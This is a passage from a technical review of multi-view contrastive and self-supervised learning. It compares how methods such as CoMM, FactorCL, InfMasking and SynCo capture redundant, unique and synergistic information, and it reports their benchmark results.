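Subtracting the third equation from the first gives I(v1;T|v2) = Q1 + S. The tag contributes 1 bit to Q1, and XOR contributes 1 bit to S. The three equations have four unknowns, so mutual information alone does not determine their values, and the theory also requires a definition of redundancy.

Dufumier and colleagues designed CoMM to learn all four terms. A single network fuses both views into one representation. Training makes two distorted copies of the complete pair and uses InfoNCE to match their representations. It also matches each of these with representations made from one view while the other is masked.

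The photograph example shows why fusion helps. The two crops share 5 bits, but the first crop and the complete pair share all 10 bits of the first crop. The tag is therefore shared information, and contrastive training favors representations that keep it. The same is true of the noise, unless the distortions change it.

CoMM's theory relies on a condition similar to FactorCL's. If X is the complete pair and X′ is its distorted copy, then I(X;X′) must equal I(X;T). As with InfoMin's sweet spot, this condition sets only the amount of information, so the 3 bits that X′ keeps could be about the background. The theory therefore also requires X′ to keep the target information.

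Dufumier and colleagues tested CoMM on pairs of Trifeature images that had the same shape but independent textures. For synergy, they trained on pairs that followed a rule linking the first image's texture to the second's colour. A linear readout then had to tell whether new pairs obeyed the rule:

| Method | Shape (shared) | Texture (unique) | Rule (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% |
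| Matching across views | 100.0% | 11.6% | 50.0% |
| Matching across and within views | 99.7% | 86.9% | 50.0% |
| FactorCL | 99.8% | 62.5% | 46.5% |
| CoMM | 99.9% | 87.8% | 71.9% |

Matching across views lost the texture almost completely, as the theory predicts for unshared information. The last column is harder to interpret. In the training pairs, the first texture determined the second colour, so the two were shared information, unlike the independent bits in XOR. The other methods may also have kept the information despite scoring 50%, because a linear readout of two separate representations cannot generally detect whether a texture and a colour belong together, even if both are present. When Dufumier and colleagues replaced CoMM's fusion network with a linear one, its score on the rule also fell to 50%.

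On real data, CoMM did much better than FactorCL on sentiment in YouTube videos (67.5% against 51.2% in the CoMM paper's comparison) and on sarcasm (63.9% against 55.8%). Its lead was smaller on humour, and FactorCL did slightly better on hospital records. CoMM used no labels, but it came within about 3 points of the labelled version of FactorCL on sentiment and almost matched it on humour.

In another experiment, models predicted film genres from posters and plot summaries. CLIP's published weights scored 58.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Further training to match posters with summaries lowered the score to 54.5, while training with CoMM from the same weights raised it to 61.5.

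In *QUEST* (2024), Song, Gong and colleagues gave each view a shared vector and a unique vector, trained to be perpendicular. Training also aligns the shared vectors across views, and the cross products of each view's shared and unique vectors, so that both views' vectors lie in a common plane. This may constrain the unique vectors more than intended. In three dimensions, a shared vector and its cross product with a perpendicular unique vector determine the unique vector's direction. If both alignments were perfect, the two views' unique vectors would point the same way and could differ only in length.

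### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods all drop redundancy but differ in how they identify what is relevant to the task. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses labels. It first extracts Gács and Körner's common information and compresses it to what predicts the label, then learns a compressed unique representation for each view. To keep these parts separate, it minimises an estimate of their mutual information. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value does not guarantee that the parts share little information. FactorCL uses an upper bound instead.

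The other proposals train without labels. *InfMasking* (2025) criticises CoMM for mainly improving redundant and unique information. It hides random features while the network fuses the views, then matches the results with the complete fused representation. *InfMasking* (2026) is a variational version that keeps CoMM's set-up. *SynCo* (2026) removes from the fused representation whatever a linear predictor can obtain from single views, and trains on the remainder. This keeps the XOR of two separate bits, but it can also keep a nonlinear function of one view, such as the XOR of two bits in the same crop, which is not synergy.

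*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a second fusion network to capture synergy, the information that views carry only jointly. Training pushes this network's output to match the fused representation of the other distorted copy and to point in a different direction from the single-view representations. Wen and colleagues argue that only synergy can satisfy the matching term. But the fused representation also contains redundant and unique information, which could satisfy it too, so isolating synergy depends on the penalty for similar directions. They acknowledge that their loss, which rewards alignment and spread, is not a strict information bottleneck.

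The label-free proposals compare as follows:

| Method | Stand-in for the target | Main objective | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InfMasking* (2025) | Distortions, as in CoMM | Match masked and complete fusions | Captures synergy in controlled tests |
| *SynCo* | Inherited from the method it extends | Train on what single views do not predict linearly | Best synergy score in its Trifeature comparison |
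| Wen and colleagues | Distortions, as in CoMM | Separate network for synergy | 79.1% on the Trifeature rule, against 71.4% for CoMM |
| Rizou and colleagues | Distortions of each view | Shared and unique parts for every pair of views | Best on two of three video datasets |

The gains on real data depend on whether the baseline is the rerun or the published version of CoMM's results. On YouTube sentiment, Wen and colleagues obtained 67.4% with their own method and 63.7% when they reran CoMM, but Dufumier and colleagues had reported 67.5% for CoMM. In predicting the position of a robot's hand, the new method's squared error was 5.74 × 10⁻⁴, lower than the rerun's 7.96 × 10⁻⁴ but higher than CoMM's published 4.55 × 10⁻⁴.

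Wen and colleagues also measured how much of a model's behaviour came from interactions between views. Their synergy objective raised this share from 5.8% to 7.3% for humour and from 1.3% to 2.5% for hospital records, averaged over 15 runs. Both increases were statistically significant, but single views still accounted for more than 90% of the behaviour.

Rizou and colleagues' method scored 62.6% on YouTube sentiment, below the 65.4% of a method by Chenyu Wang and colleagues, but did slightly better on the other two datasets. It used 7.3 million parameters, compared with 22.0 million for FactorCL. Rizou and colleagues also applied their method to cancer data, where combining the shared and unique parts of molecular measurements raised accuracy on one type of kidney cancer from 2.8% to 62.2%. With microscope slides of breast cancer, the combined parts scored 79.3%, below the 95.4% of the original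 features. Rizou and colleagues leave interactions among three or more views for future work.

According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), the decorrelation that Barlow Twins uses to reduce redundancy between its outputs also destroys synergistic information, which is available only when variables are combined. One recent method recovers this synergistic information by recalibrating the representation, according to the survey.

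### What training without labels can decide

In the photograph example, the tag and each of the four noise bits are independent coin flips that appear only in the first crop. Swapping the tag with a noise bit leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged. So even with unlimited data, any objective that depends only on that distribution gives the same score to an encoder that keeps the tag and to one that keeps the noise bit instead.

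In real images, a tag covers many neighbouring pixels, while sensor noise usually varies from pixel to pixel, so the tag may be easier for a network to represent. Preferring the tag for that reason is still a guess about future tasks, and it would be wrong for a technician who wants to detect a sensor fault.

Choosing distortions makes such a guess explicit. If each distorted copy of the first crop has new noise but the same tag, the copies share the class, the background and the tag, which total 6 bits. Matching the copies favors an encoder that keeps the tag and drops the noise. CoMM's results depended heavily on the choice of distortions. When Dufumier and colleagues stopped cropping the first image but kept all its other distortions, accuracy on that image's texture fell from 84.4% to 25.7%, and accuracy on the rule fell to chance.

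Synergy is even harder, because the useful signal may be a relationship between details that each look like noise on their own. *SynIB* (2026) corrupts features during training to expose such relationships. Its ideal version corrupts exactly the synergistic features, which is possible only in synthetic data where the researchers know which features those are. On real data, it must mask features at random or learn a mask.

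The number of possible relationships grows quickly with the number of unshared bits. The first crop has five unshared bits and the second has four, so there are (2⁵ − 1)(2⁴ − 1) = 465 ways to XOR at least one bit from each crop, and any of these combinations could be a later target. An encoder that keeps all nine bits has the information needed for every combination, but a linear readout can use only those the network has already computed, and the training pairs don't favor computing any one over another.
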